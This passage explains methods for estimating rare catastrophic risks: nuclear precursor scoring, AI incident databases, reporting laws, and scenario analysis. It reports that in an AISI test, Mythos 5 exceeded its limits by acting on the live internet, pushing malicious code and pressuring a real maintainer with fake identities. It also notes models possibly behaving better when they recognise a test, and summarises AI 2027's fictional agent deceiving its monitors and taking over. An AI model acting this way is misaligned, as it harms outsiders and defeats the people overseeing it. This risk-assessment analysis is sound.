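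The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's placement of the route and its failure to act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. The board also asked the FAA to define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. By then the FAA had closed part of Route 4, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*.

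Even with a complete count, the FAA would have needed to estimate how likely the closest encounters were to end in a collision before it could know how urgent the problem was. If one in 1,000 did, the airport could expect a collision about every 38 years, but if one in 100 did, it could expect one about every four years.

### How nuclear engineers score a near miss

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes this kind of estimate for reactors. Its Accident Sequence Precursor programme began in 1979, on the advice of a group that had reviewed the 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The programme estimates how likely each event was to lead to core damage, meaning serious damage to the nuclear fuel.

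According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, plant owners must report certain failures and shutdowns, and NRC staff check each report against a list of criteria to find those that deserve analysis. For these, they either use an existing risk evaluation from the agency's inspection programme or run a computer model of the plant. In the model, analysts mark the equipment that failed as failed and leave everything else at its normal chance of failing, even if it worked during the event, because it might not work next time.

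The calculation depends on what happened. When an event disturbs the plant and forces the safety systems to respond, analysts calculate the probability of core damage given that disturbance and any accompanying failures. They call this the *conditional core damage probability*. In July 2024, for example, a reactor at the South Texas Project lost its outside power supply and shut down, and its emergency diesel generators started. The NRC put this probability at four in a million.

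In other cases, safety equipment is broken for a time but isn't needed. The analysts then calculate how much the fault increased the probability of core damage while it lasted. Suppose a plant's *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year, is 10 in a million. A broken diesel generator raises it to 30 in a million for three months. The frequency is 20 in a million higher for a quarter of a year, so the fault adds five in a million to the probability of core damage.

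An event counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million. The NRC calls it important at one in 10,000 and significant at one in 1,000. Some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances, based on the risk from a standard type of shutdown at that plant, so that routine shutdowns do not fill the list. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored six in a million but did not qualify, because Waterford's threshold is 18 in a million.

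According to the *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025), plant owners filed 165 reports for 2024, and the first screening removed 141. The NRC analysed the other 24 and found nine precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no owner had reported in this way. One of the events that did not qualify happened at Watts Bar in Tennessee, where an operator closed the wrong valve and disabled half of a cooling system while the other half was out of service for maintenance. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later, and the NRC rated the safety significance as very low. Six of the ten precursors involved faults in emergency diesel generators or their supporting equipment. Knowing this helps engineers decide what to inspect, whatever the exact probabilities are.

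The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them, in which plants lost their outside power supply, accounted for about 65% of the total risk. On average, each of these two carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the others, so a simple count of precursors would be a poor measure of how close the industry had come to an accident.

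Hunter found no significant increase in the number of precursors and took this as a sign that oversight remains effective. The total risk also showed no significant trend, but this is weaker evidence because two events make up most of the total, and one more like them could change the result. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (June 2026) has later figures.

### Twelve precursors at the utilities

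The regulator in the running example can use the same method. Suppose it requires the 200 utilities to report any fault that an AI agent introduced and that could have led to a regional blackout, and promises not to penalise those that do. They report twelve such faults from the past two years. For each one, engineers estimate the chance that it would have led to a multi-day regional blackout, given what had already gone wrong and the safeguards that remained.

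| Chance of a blackout, given the event | Number of events | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 0.01 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.050 |
| All | 12 | 0.088 |

The total, 0.088, is the number of blackouts the regulator would have expected from these twelve events. Dividing it by 400 utility-years gives a rate of 0.00022 per utility-year, or about one blackout every 23 years for the whole fleet. This rate is about 1/34 of the upper bound from the rule of three and less than a fifth of the estimate from the Jeffreys prior. It also fits the clean record, since at this rate the chance of two years without a blackout is about 92%.

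The single worst event accounts for over half of the total, so the regulator should examine it first. If a second team of engineers put its chance of becoming a blackout at 0.01 instead of 0.05, the rate would fall to 1.2 in 10,000, and if they put it at 0.2, the rate would rise to 6 in 10,000. By contrast, if the utilities had overlooked another eight events like the eight mildest, adding them would raise the total by only 9%.

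Chance also affects how many severe events occur in two years. A count of one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 such events per 400 utility-years. At the top of that range, events of this severity would contribute 0.28 to the total instead of 0.05. The regulator should therefore treat 2.2 in 10,000 as a rough estimate. Unreported events could also make it too low, since one more precursor scored at 0.05 would raise the rate by more than half.

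The method can also count the same risk twice. Suppose agents write 100 faulty updates a year. Testing misses one in ten of these, and engineers fail to reverse one in 100 of those that get through, so the true rate is 0.1 blackouts a year. An assessor might score each of the 90 updates that testing caught at 0.001, because testing could have missed them, and each of the ten that got through at 0.01. The total would be 0.19, almost twice the true rate. Scoring all 100 faulty updates at 0.001, or only the ten that got through at 0.01, gives the correct figure.

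An estimate based on precursors also leaves out any path to disaster whose first steps have not yet occurred. If all the agents shared a hidden fault that could disable several safeguards at once, the blackout might be the first sign of it. The twelve events contain no evidence about such a fault, so the assessor has to identify that possibility by another method.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

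Scoring each event takes expert work, and many companies have counted minor accidents instead. Their reasoning goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety managers often draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Many came to believe that major and minor accidents have the same causes, so that preventing minor ones would reduce deaths in proportion.

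Nobody can check Heinrich's figures, because his original records have not survived. The safety engineer Fred Manuele, a leading critic, looked for them without success. A fixed ratio is also implausible, since a fall from a roof is far more likely to kill than a cut from a kitchen knife. A factory that prevents hundreds of cuts will improve its injury statistics without reducing the risk of a fatal fall.

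The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery showed how misleading those statistics can be. It killed 15 people at a site whose injury rate had been improving. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker concluded that BP had mistaken its falling injury rate for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the vent system from which the fuel escaped had released flammable vapour several times in the previous decade. Those releases were precursors of the explosion, and so were better evidence of the risk than BP's injury rate, which mostly counted unrelated injuries.

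Heinrich's own claim was about similar accidents, which makes it easier to defend. The crew that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles had made the same mistake as the crew that hit it, and the 2013 near miss at Reagan National happened in the same area as the collision. An assessor should therefore ask whether a small event could have continued into the catastrophe if one or two more safeguards had failed. For the utilities, an agent's faulty update to the software that balances a regional grid would pass this test, but a billing error by the same agent probably would not, even if many customers complained.

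Even for relevant events, a high count can be a good sign. Barnett and Alexander Wang compared large American airlines in 2000 and found that those with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. One possible reason is that careful airlines notice and report more of what goes wrong. If three of the twelve precursors came from one utility, the regulator should find out how hard the other utilities had looked before deciding that this utility's agents were the most dangerous.

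## Reading the incident record for AI

The regulator in the running example learned of twelve faults because it could order 200 utilities to report them. Nobody has that power over AI as a whole. Journalists, courts and a few companies make AI incidents public, and several organizations collect what they publish. These collections show an assessor what kinds of harm AI has caused, but they are a poor guide to how often those harms occur.

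### Three collections

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive. Its editors decide whether the case qualifies and write a short summary, working from news articles, court filings, official reports and company disclosures. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. To judge whether the AI played a part, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. They do not investigate the allegations.

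An event counts as a near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the editors usually leave the event out. A nuclear engineer looking for precursors would want to keep it, because the automatic shutdown may have been the last safeguard left.

The AI Incident Database's editors had numbered 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026, and its *Large language model developers* page has since listed what appears to be number 1783. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts by theme the 148 incidents added from May to July.

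| Kind of incident | New entries |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence and misinformation | 25 |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 |
| Robots, driverless cars and other physical systems | 18 |
| Fake or abusive sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
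| Decisions by governments and other institutions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Much of the list consists of people using AI to deceive or abuse others. The agents and cybersecurity group, which is the closest to loss of control, has 11 entries, some of which also involve human criminals.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups more than 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the roughly 1,000 events that involve AI into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. Many of the hazards are potential dangers, not near misses. For example, one entry from September 2026 is based on an article about how spies and hackers might misuse AI, and the monitor's own explanation states that no harm had occurred.

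The OECD's monitor is about ten times the size of AIID, but its exact size is unclear. Two of its results pages from mid-September 2026 gave totals of about 17,000 and 17,600. The description of its method gives the daily intake as about 10 incidents and hazards in one place and 30 in another.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify reports from the AI Incident Database (AIID) by cause, type of risk and severity. It adds no incidents of its own, so seeing an AIID trend in the tracker too does not independently confirm it. Systems for generating video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository, which runs the tracker.

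### Sorting incidents by harm

A taxonomy can sort incidents by what went wrong in the technology or by who was harmed and how. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes both kinds. The best-known harm taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University.

CSET's framework requires four elements: an AI system, an entity that was or could be harmed, the harm itself, and a direct link between the harm and the system's behaviour. The analyst then classifies the harm as tangible, such as an injury or a financial loss, or intangible, such as a violation of privacy. Tangible harm is an event if it happened, a near miss if it nearly happened, and an issue if it is only a possibility. The analyst also records the sector and whether people were harmed because of a trait such as race.

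On 22 March 2026 a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics reportedly crashed into a Chicago bus shelter after failing to detect the glass. AIID lists this as Incident 1567. The robot is the AI system, the shelter's owner is the harmed entity, and the failure to detect glass is the direct link between them. Because the shelter was damaged, the crash is a tangible harm event involving property. If a passer-by had pulled the robot aside in time, the event would have been a near miss. A laboratory report that such robots detect glass poorly would describe an issue.

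This classification omits how likely the robot was to hit someone waiting for a bus, which is what an analyst of precursors would most want to know. A crash into an empty shelter at night gets the same label as one that narrowly misses a passenger.

Severity ratings do not fill that gap, because they also describe the harm that occurred. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* page describes a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) that builds on CSET's taxonomy. For the Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final joint ratings at least that well, but this is a low standard, and ten incidents are too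 few to rank the models confidently. Because the reviewers agreed so little, small changes in average severity from year to year are weak evidence of a real trend.

To improve the data, CSET also recommends combining mandatory reports from organizations with voluntary reports and reports from the public. Each report would include a standard set of facts about the event, the harm and the system.

### What the counts leave out

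Atherton and McGregor warn that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language stories are probably overrepresented in the incident record, while harm inside private organizations is easily missed. For example, if an engineer at a utility quickly reverses an agent's faulty update, reporters are unlikely to hear about it.

The editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton became curious about fake videos in Kosovo's election and worked backwards through the local press. At least 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Which entries are new depends on when editors found a case rather than when it happened, and fewer than half of the 148 have incident dates between May and July.

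Even when an event is public, AI's role in it may be disputed. Incident 1552 is a fatal crash into a Texas home in which the driver reportedly said that a Tesla's driver-assistance mode was on. AIID can list this as an allegation, but someone counting deaths caused by driver assistance would need the car's data. After a blackout, investigators might have similar trouble telling an AI agent's mistake from an existing software fault.

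Duplicates push the counts up. The OECD monitor adds articles to an event for four days, and according to its description, later articles are likely to appear as separate events. A death, the resulting lawsuit and the verdict could therefore count as three events. AIID's editors attach later reports to the original incident, though they sometimes create one entry for a campaign and another for an important event within it.

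Some harms also have no obvious moment or victim. In Incident 1618, the apartment owner UDR allegedly used RealPage's algorithms to set rents in San Diego. If the allegation is true, many tenants may each have paid somewhat too much for months, without a single event for a reporter to describe. AIID lists the case because of a lawsuit, and gives no date for it. When a study finds a statistical pattern but no identifiable cases, the editors class it as an issue and don't count it as an incident.

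The most serious gap for a risk assessor is exposure. None of these collections measures how much people use the systems, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded

Suppose that use of AI doubles and the share of incidents that reach a database rises from 10% to 15%. The number of recorded incidents triples, even though each use is as safe as before. Booth (2026) reports in TIME that incident reports in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Growth in use and press attention could explain the whole increase, or more dangerous systems could account for part of it.

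The figures for 2026 are no easier to interpret. AIID added 108 incidents from November to January, 109 from February to April and then 148. The Kosovo entries alone equal more than a third of that last increase of 39. The OECD finds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could happen simply because newspapers now write more about AI companies' share prices. A rising count can still reflect more total harm, since a product that is just as safe as before but used twice as much hurts twice as many people.

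An empty or nearly empty category is even harder to interpret. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only one incident in the tracker scores above negligible for direct environmental damage. This could mean that AI rarely does such damage, or that journalists rarely trace damage to an AI system. An assessor can adjust the rule of three for unreported events. If the assessor would hear of only a share d of events, a clean record supports an upper bound of 3/(n × d) instead of 3/n, which is ten times higher when d is one in ten. Calculating either bound requires a figure for n.

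For the utilities, n is 400. Everyone would notice the blackout, but investigators might not recognise that an agent had caused it. If they would recognise this only half the time, the bound rises from 0.0075 to 0.015 per utility-year. A global catastrophe from loss of control would be hard to miss, so the lack of a recorded one is good evidence that none has happened. It is much weaker evidence about next year's risk, because the most capable systems have been in use only briefly.

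### What developers must report

Mandatory reporting could capture some incidents that the press misses. California's SB 53 has required incident reports from developers of the most advanced models since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will require them from January 2027. The EU AI Act imposes a similar duty, and its voluntary code of practice sets out deadlines.

| Rules | Deadline | What triggers a report | Events without harm |
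|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury caused by loss of control or by tampering with or theft of a model; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls and so makes catastrophe materially more likely | Only the deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Much the same list | Only the deception |
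| EU AI Act and code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Mostly excluded, though theft of a model counts as a serious breach |

The thresholds are high. In California, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The $50 billion blackout exceeds the damage threshold, but the law also requires certain conduct, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. An agent's accidental error in a software update might not qualify. In Europe, lawyers could argue over whether a blackout that ends after several days is "irreversible", although any deaths would require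 a report anyway.

None of the twelve faults at the utilities would clearly trigger a report under these rules, because in every case someone or something prevented the harm. The EU code calls for data on related near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, which is too late for them to serve as a warning. Neither state offers developers a waiver like the one that encourages pilots to report their own mistakes, and California plans to publish only anonymized yearly summaries. The new rules should therefore improve knowledge of the worst events much more than of their precursors.

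### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a possible precursor in its own work. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking challenge that the institute set seven models on a simulated network. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

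In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but judged that several cases had come close to causing it and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

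The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within its limits. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the conduct, because agents also broke the limits in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

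One possible excuse is that the model thought the people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the situation in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies.

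The event fits the definition of a precursor if the catastrophe is an AI agent spreading malicious code through software that many organizations use. To give it a conditional probability, an analyst would need to know how often maintainers accept such code under pressure, how far it would spread before anyone found it, and how likely it would then be to cause disaster. Some evidence exists for the early steps. In 2024 an attacker, apparently human and also helped by invented identities, got a back door into XZ Utils, a tool included in many Linux systems, and an engineer found it largely by luck before it had spread widely. One success is little evidence of how often such attempts fail, so researchers would have to study attempts that maintainers rejected or run trials with maintainers who had agreed to take part. The analyst would also have to decide whether to assume the filters are on,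 as they are for the public.

How often agents would start down this path is just as uncertain. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a much lower rate. The company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which its models might have had internet access and found three cases of unauthorized access to real systems, or about one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed, and a scan of about 481 million transcripts of many kinds found no others as serious.

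The two rates differ by a factor of nearly 10,000. They cover different models, tasks and kinds of misconduct, and in Anthropic's cases the testers had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access. An assessor who needs a rate for ordinary use has no good reason to adopt either one or a figure between them.

### Whether tests belong in the record

The AI Incident Database's editors normally exclude failures that stay inside a test, but they entered this one as *Incident 1633* because it reached real people. SB 53's reporting requirement instead exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exemption probably would not have applied, because AISI was measuring hacking skill. But the agent deceived outsiders rather than its developer and hurt nobody, so the law probably didn't require Anthropic to report it.

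There is a good case for recording bad conduct even when it occurs only in a test. Testers know how many runs they made, so they can calculate how often the conduct occurred, while news reports lack that total. They also have complete logs and can repeat the event with one condition changed. Tests can reveal a danger before the public is exposed to it, as test flights do for a new aircraft.

Testers, however, often remove safeguards and choose tasks that provoke misconduct. Adding their results to ordinary incidents would make the count depend on how much testing companies did, so the company that searched hardest and disclosed most would look the most dangerous. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.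 Their replays support this advice because they show that the model had very poor grounds for that belief.

Good behavior in a test deserves less trust when the model may have known it was being tested. Newer models behaved better in the investigations of the July incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If the cause was awareness, the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

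Test results are best kept in a separate list that states the number of runs, the safeguards in place and the instructions given. The entry for AISI's test would record unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs, with the internet open, the filters off and no instruction to leave outsiders alone. Jackson and colleagues describe probability models that analysts can update with both test results and observed incidents, giving each kind of evidence its own weight.

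## Writing scenarios for events that have not happened

The twelve faults at the utilities all came from agents' own mistakes, so they aren't evidence of what a criminal could do with the same agents. To consider a sequence of events that nobody has observed, an assessor has to write it out. Scenario analysis means working out specific ways the future could go, with or without assigning them probabilities.

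### Building a set

The first step is to state the harm precisely enough that people could later agree on whether it happened. For example, "A region loses power for several days, at a cost of $50 billion" is precise enough, but "AI damages the grid" is too vague.

The assessor then works forward from the hazard, asking what could happen next. For example, an agent installs a faulty update, testing misses it, and part of the grid shuts down. The assessor also works backward from the dark region, asking what must have happened just before. This often reveals steps that the forward pass missed. A region stays dark for days only if the power fails and engineers then cannot restore it, but someone who starts from the faulty update is likely to stop at the outage and miss the failed restoration.

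Jackson and colleagues describe a framework for AI that traces paths in both directions. It also treats a system's incompetence and competence as separate sources of danger. An agent that fails to notice its own mistake needs different safeguards from an agent that can hide it.

Next the assessor varies the people and the safeguards. The agent's supplier might be careless, a criminal might take control of the agent, or an engineer might approve its work without reading it. Each safeguard might work, fail, or have been switched off to save time. This soon produces too many scenarios to use, and ten versions of the faulty update are little more useful than one. The assessor can usually merge two scenarios if the same safeguard would stop both, but should keep any that no existing safeguard would stop, even if it looks odd.

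Touzet and colleagues find that most public AI scenarios still stay within one field, such as cyberattacks, and do not usually follow the whole chain from hazard to harm.

### Exploring, planning and rehearsing

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, made scenarios popular in the 1950s. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so he wrote out how one might start, escalate and end. The oil company Shell adapted the method for business. Before the 1973 oil shock, Pierre Wack's planning team showed Shell's managers scenarios in which the producing countries held back oil and the price jumped. Much of the evidence that this helped comes from Shell's own planners, so it is hard to say how much the scenarios changed the company's decisions.

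Exploratory scenarios like Kahn's and Wack's are meant to make people consider futures they would otherwise ignore, and they usually come in sets without probabilities. Emergency planners have narrower questions, such as how many hospital beds to prepare, and British officials use a "reasonable worst case" to answer them. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) defines this as the worst plausible form of a hazard, after discounting extreme or implausible versions. The agency then assesses how likely that case is within five years and what effects it would have. This gives every hospital and council the same target, but a single case has to represent the whole range of possible emergencies.

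In a tabletop exercise, officials rehearse a scenario by playing their own roles, receiving news in stages and making decisions before they know the outcome. The exercise can show that two departments are each relying on the other to act, but it cannot show how they would handle a problem the organisers left out.

### Britain's plans for a pandemic

*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, explains why Britain's national risk assessment, written strategy and long series of exercises did not help more during the Covid-19 pandemic. Before it, many people thought Britain was among the best-prepared countries in the world for a pandemic.

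From 2005 the British government's assessments ranked pandemic influenza as the most serious civil emergency the country faced. When Matt Hancock became health secretary in 2018, officials told him that the chance of a flu pandemic was 3% a year and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. The 3% came from counting three pandemics in the twentieth century.

The assessments had just two scenarios for infectious disease. In the 2019 edition, the first was an influenza pandemic that made half the population ill and killed 820,000 people. The second was an outbreak of any new disease other than influenza, with 200 deaths. Officials had modelled it on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus that never spread widely in Britain. The expert committee behind the figures had warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything larger. Even so, the assessments included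 no pandemic of a disease other than influenza, because officials assumed that influenza would represent all pandemics well enough.

This omission affected how the country prepared. The influenza scenario left out countermeasures, so planners treated mass illness as unavoidable and concentrated on coping with it. The scenario for a new disease included effective contact tracing, but only for an outbreak of about 2,000 cases. Nobody planned for testing, tracing and quarantine on a national scale or assessed the side effects of such measures. Between February and April 2020 the economy shrank by 25%, partly because of a lockdown that no risk assessment had examined.

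The exercises had similar gaps. Exercise Cygnus, one of the major exercises, ran from 18 to 20 October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from government, the health service, local emergency planning groups and prisons. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2020) describes a scenario that began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic, with vaccine ordered but not yet available. The pandemic would infect up to half the population and kill 200,000 to 400,000 people. Ministers and officials worked through four simulated meetings of COBR, the government's crisis committee.

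Cygnus revealed weaknesses that would have been useful to know about against almost any virus. Public Health England concluded that the country's plans and capability were "not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Local planners doubted that care homes could take the patients hospitals intended to discharge. Participants also made decisions about mass burials and rationing treatment without considering how the public would react. But because the scenario began in week seven of the outbreak, nobody could practise stopping it early.

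Exercise Alice, held eight months before Cygnus, had come closer to what happened in 2020. It simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, that grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with 650 possible contacts. Participants asked for a briefing on how South Korea had handled its 2015 MERS outbreak, when it quarantined about 17,000 people, and for a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the exercise's twelve actions to anyone, and it completed neither of these two. Alice's outbreak was small, and Cygnus simulated a national emergency but with a different kind of virus. Hallett found that nobody in the department or at Public Health England had looked at both exercises and asked how Britain might stop a new disease from causing a pandemic.

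Katharine Hammond, who ran the unit that produced the risk assessments, told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything. Her unit did not have the staff to develop many pandemic scenarios, so it aimed to build general capabilities that the country could adapt. Other witnesses called Covid-19 a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could have foreseen it. Hallett rejected this because SARS and MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause deadly outbreaks. In 2018 the World Health Organization's list of diseases needing urgent research included both, along with "Disease X", a placeholder for an infection not yet known.

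A scenario about any unfamiliar virus that spread widely before there was a vaccine would have led the planners to ask how many people the country could test and where it would isolate them. They did not have to guess that a coronavirus would come next, though the missing scenario is easier to name in hindsight than it was in 2014.

Better scenarios would still not have been enough, because work already known to be unfinished was being delayed. The board that ministers set up after Cygnus did not meet between November 2018 and November 2019, and preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal took priority over much of its work.

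Hallett recommends a wider range of scenarios, more attention to prevention and a national exercise at least every three years. She also wants officials to give less weight to likelihood. That is good advice for choosing scenarios, because earlier assessments left out any risk with less than a 1-in-20,000 chance of occurring within five years, and nobody can estimate such small chances reliably. It is less helpful for dividing a budget between them, which is hard to do without some judgement of likelihood.

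By mid-2024 the Cabinet Office's public National Risk Register included variations of its pandemic scenario with different pathogens and routes of transmission. Its main scenario was still an influenza-like illness, with up to 840,000 deaths and no successful countermeasures. In autumn 2025 thousands of people took part in Exercise Pegasus. The exercise concerned a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to the ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness but can lead to meningitis or paralysis. Unlike Cygnus, Pegasus began when the disease emerged and spent a full day on each phase, including containment. It still covered only one disease, though the government expects the lessons to apply to others.

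In March 2026 the UK government replaced its 2011 influenza strategy with the *Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* (2026), and improvements in England are due by 2030. A full report on Pegasus was due in winter 2026. In November 2026 a House of Lords committee warned in *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026) that the country was seriously underprepared for emergencies in general.

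### What people fail to notice

Overlooking a branch, as the British planners did, is common. In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people notice that a list of causes is incomplete. They used a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of causes that produce it. The full tree, for a car that would not start, had six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch.

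The researchers showed other participants a tree with three of the named branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so the share given to that branch should have risen by the total the first group had given those three.

| Branches removed | Share that "all other problems" should have had | Share that participants gave it |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.8% |
| Starting system, ignition, vandalism | 46.8% | 14.0% |
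| Battery, fuel system, other engine faults | 61.1% | 22.7% |

With the starting system, ignition and vandalism gone, the share should have grown sixfold, but it did not even double. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. Telling participants to consider whether the tree was complete helped only a little. Some people may have counted a missing cause under a remaining branch, such as a faulty starter motor under the battery, and later researchers argued that this explains part of the effect. Even if they are right, an incomplete tree is no safer to use, because readers would still believe it covered more than it did.

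An assessor should publish the scenarios with a list of what they leave out and why. Reminding assessors to look for gaps does little, so they also need outsiders to add missing paths to the harm. The outsiders will be more useful if they are told only what the harm is and write their own paths to it before seeing the assessor's. Hallett similarly wants a "red team" of experts from outside government to challenge the plans for pandemic exercises.

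Detail causes a different error by making a scenario seem more likely. In 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment with 115 professional forecasters at a conference in Istanbul the previous summer. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations that year. The second event cannot be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, and the first group's was 0.14%.

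Each forecaster saw only one version, which rules out an objection critics have raised to such experiments, that people who see both may take the shorter one to mean "a suspension without an invasion". A better explanation is that the invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, and forecasters who had to imagine their own reason struggled to think of a good one. If so, the lower estimate may have been the worse of the two, because the story could have reminded the second group of a path that the first group had overlooked, much as restoring a branch to the fault tree would.

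Scenarios are useful for finding paths to a catastrophe but unreliable as a guide to how likely those paths are. Every added detail makes a scenario easier to picture but gives it another way to be wrong. If five steps must follow a starting event, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all five happen is only 33% even after the starting event has occurred. An assessor who finds one scenario especially convincing should check that it has more evidence behind it than the others and isn't just better written.

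### Scenarios for losing control of AI

Both errors are a risk with *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of this kind, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI. To prepare, the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. A Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays close behind. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any person and has goals its makers did not intend. The company relies on an older, weaker model to monitor Agent-4. Researchers find signs, but no proof, that Agent-4 is deceiving them and undermining their work on controlling it.

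A committee of company leaders and government officials then has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the story has an ending for each choice. In one, the committee continues, partly because it fears falling behind China. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, people give AI more and more authority, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, and researchers replace Agent-4 with models whose reasoning they can read. Humanity survives, but a small group of people controls the most powerful technology ever built.

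None of this is evidence of what a real AI system would do, because each step was invented. The scenario is more useful for showing which safeguards would matter if something like it happened. The company's main check on Agent-4 is a less capable monitor. The committee has to act on ambiguous evidence when the company has the most to lose by stopping. Even the happier ending leaves open who should control such systems. A company could check its own plans for all three problems without accepting the scenario's dates.

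Critics first focused on the dates. Ali Farhadi, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told *The New York Times* that the forecast did not seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. A blogger writing as titotal examined the forecasting model and found that its assumption of accelerating progress largely determined the result, whatever the abilities of current systems. The authors accepted some of this criticism and later replaced the model. When they published the story, some of them already thought a date after 2027 was more likely, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

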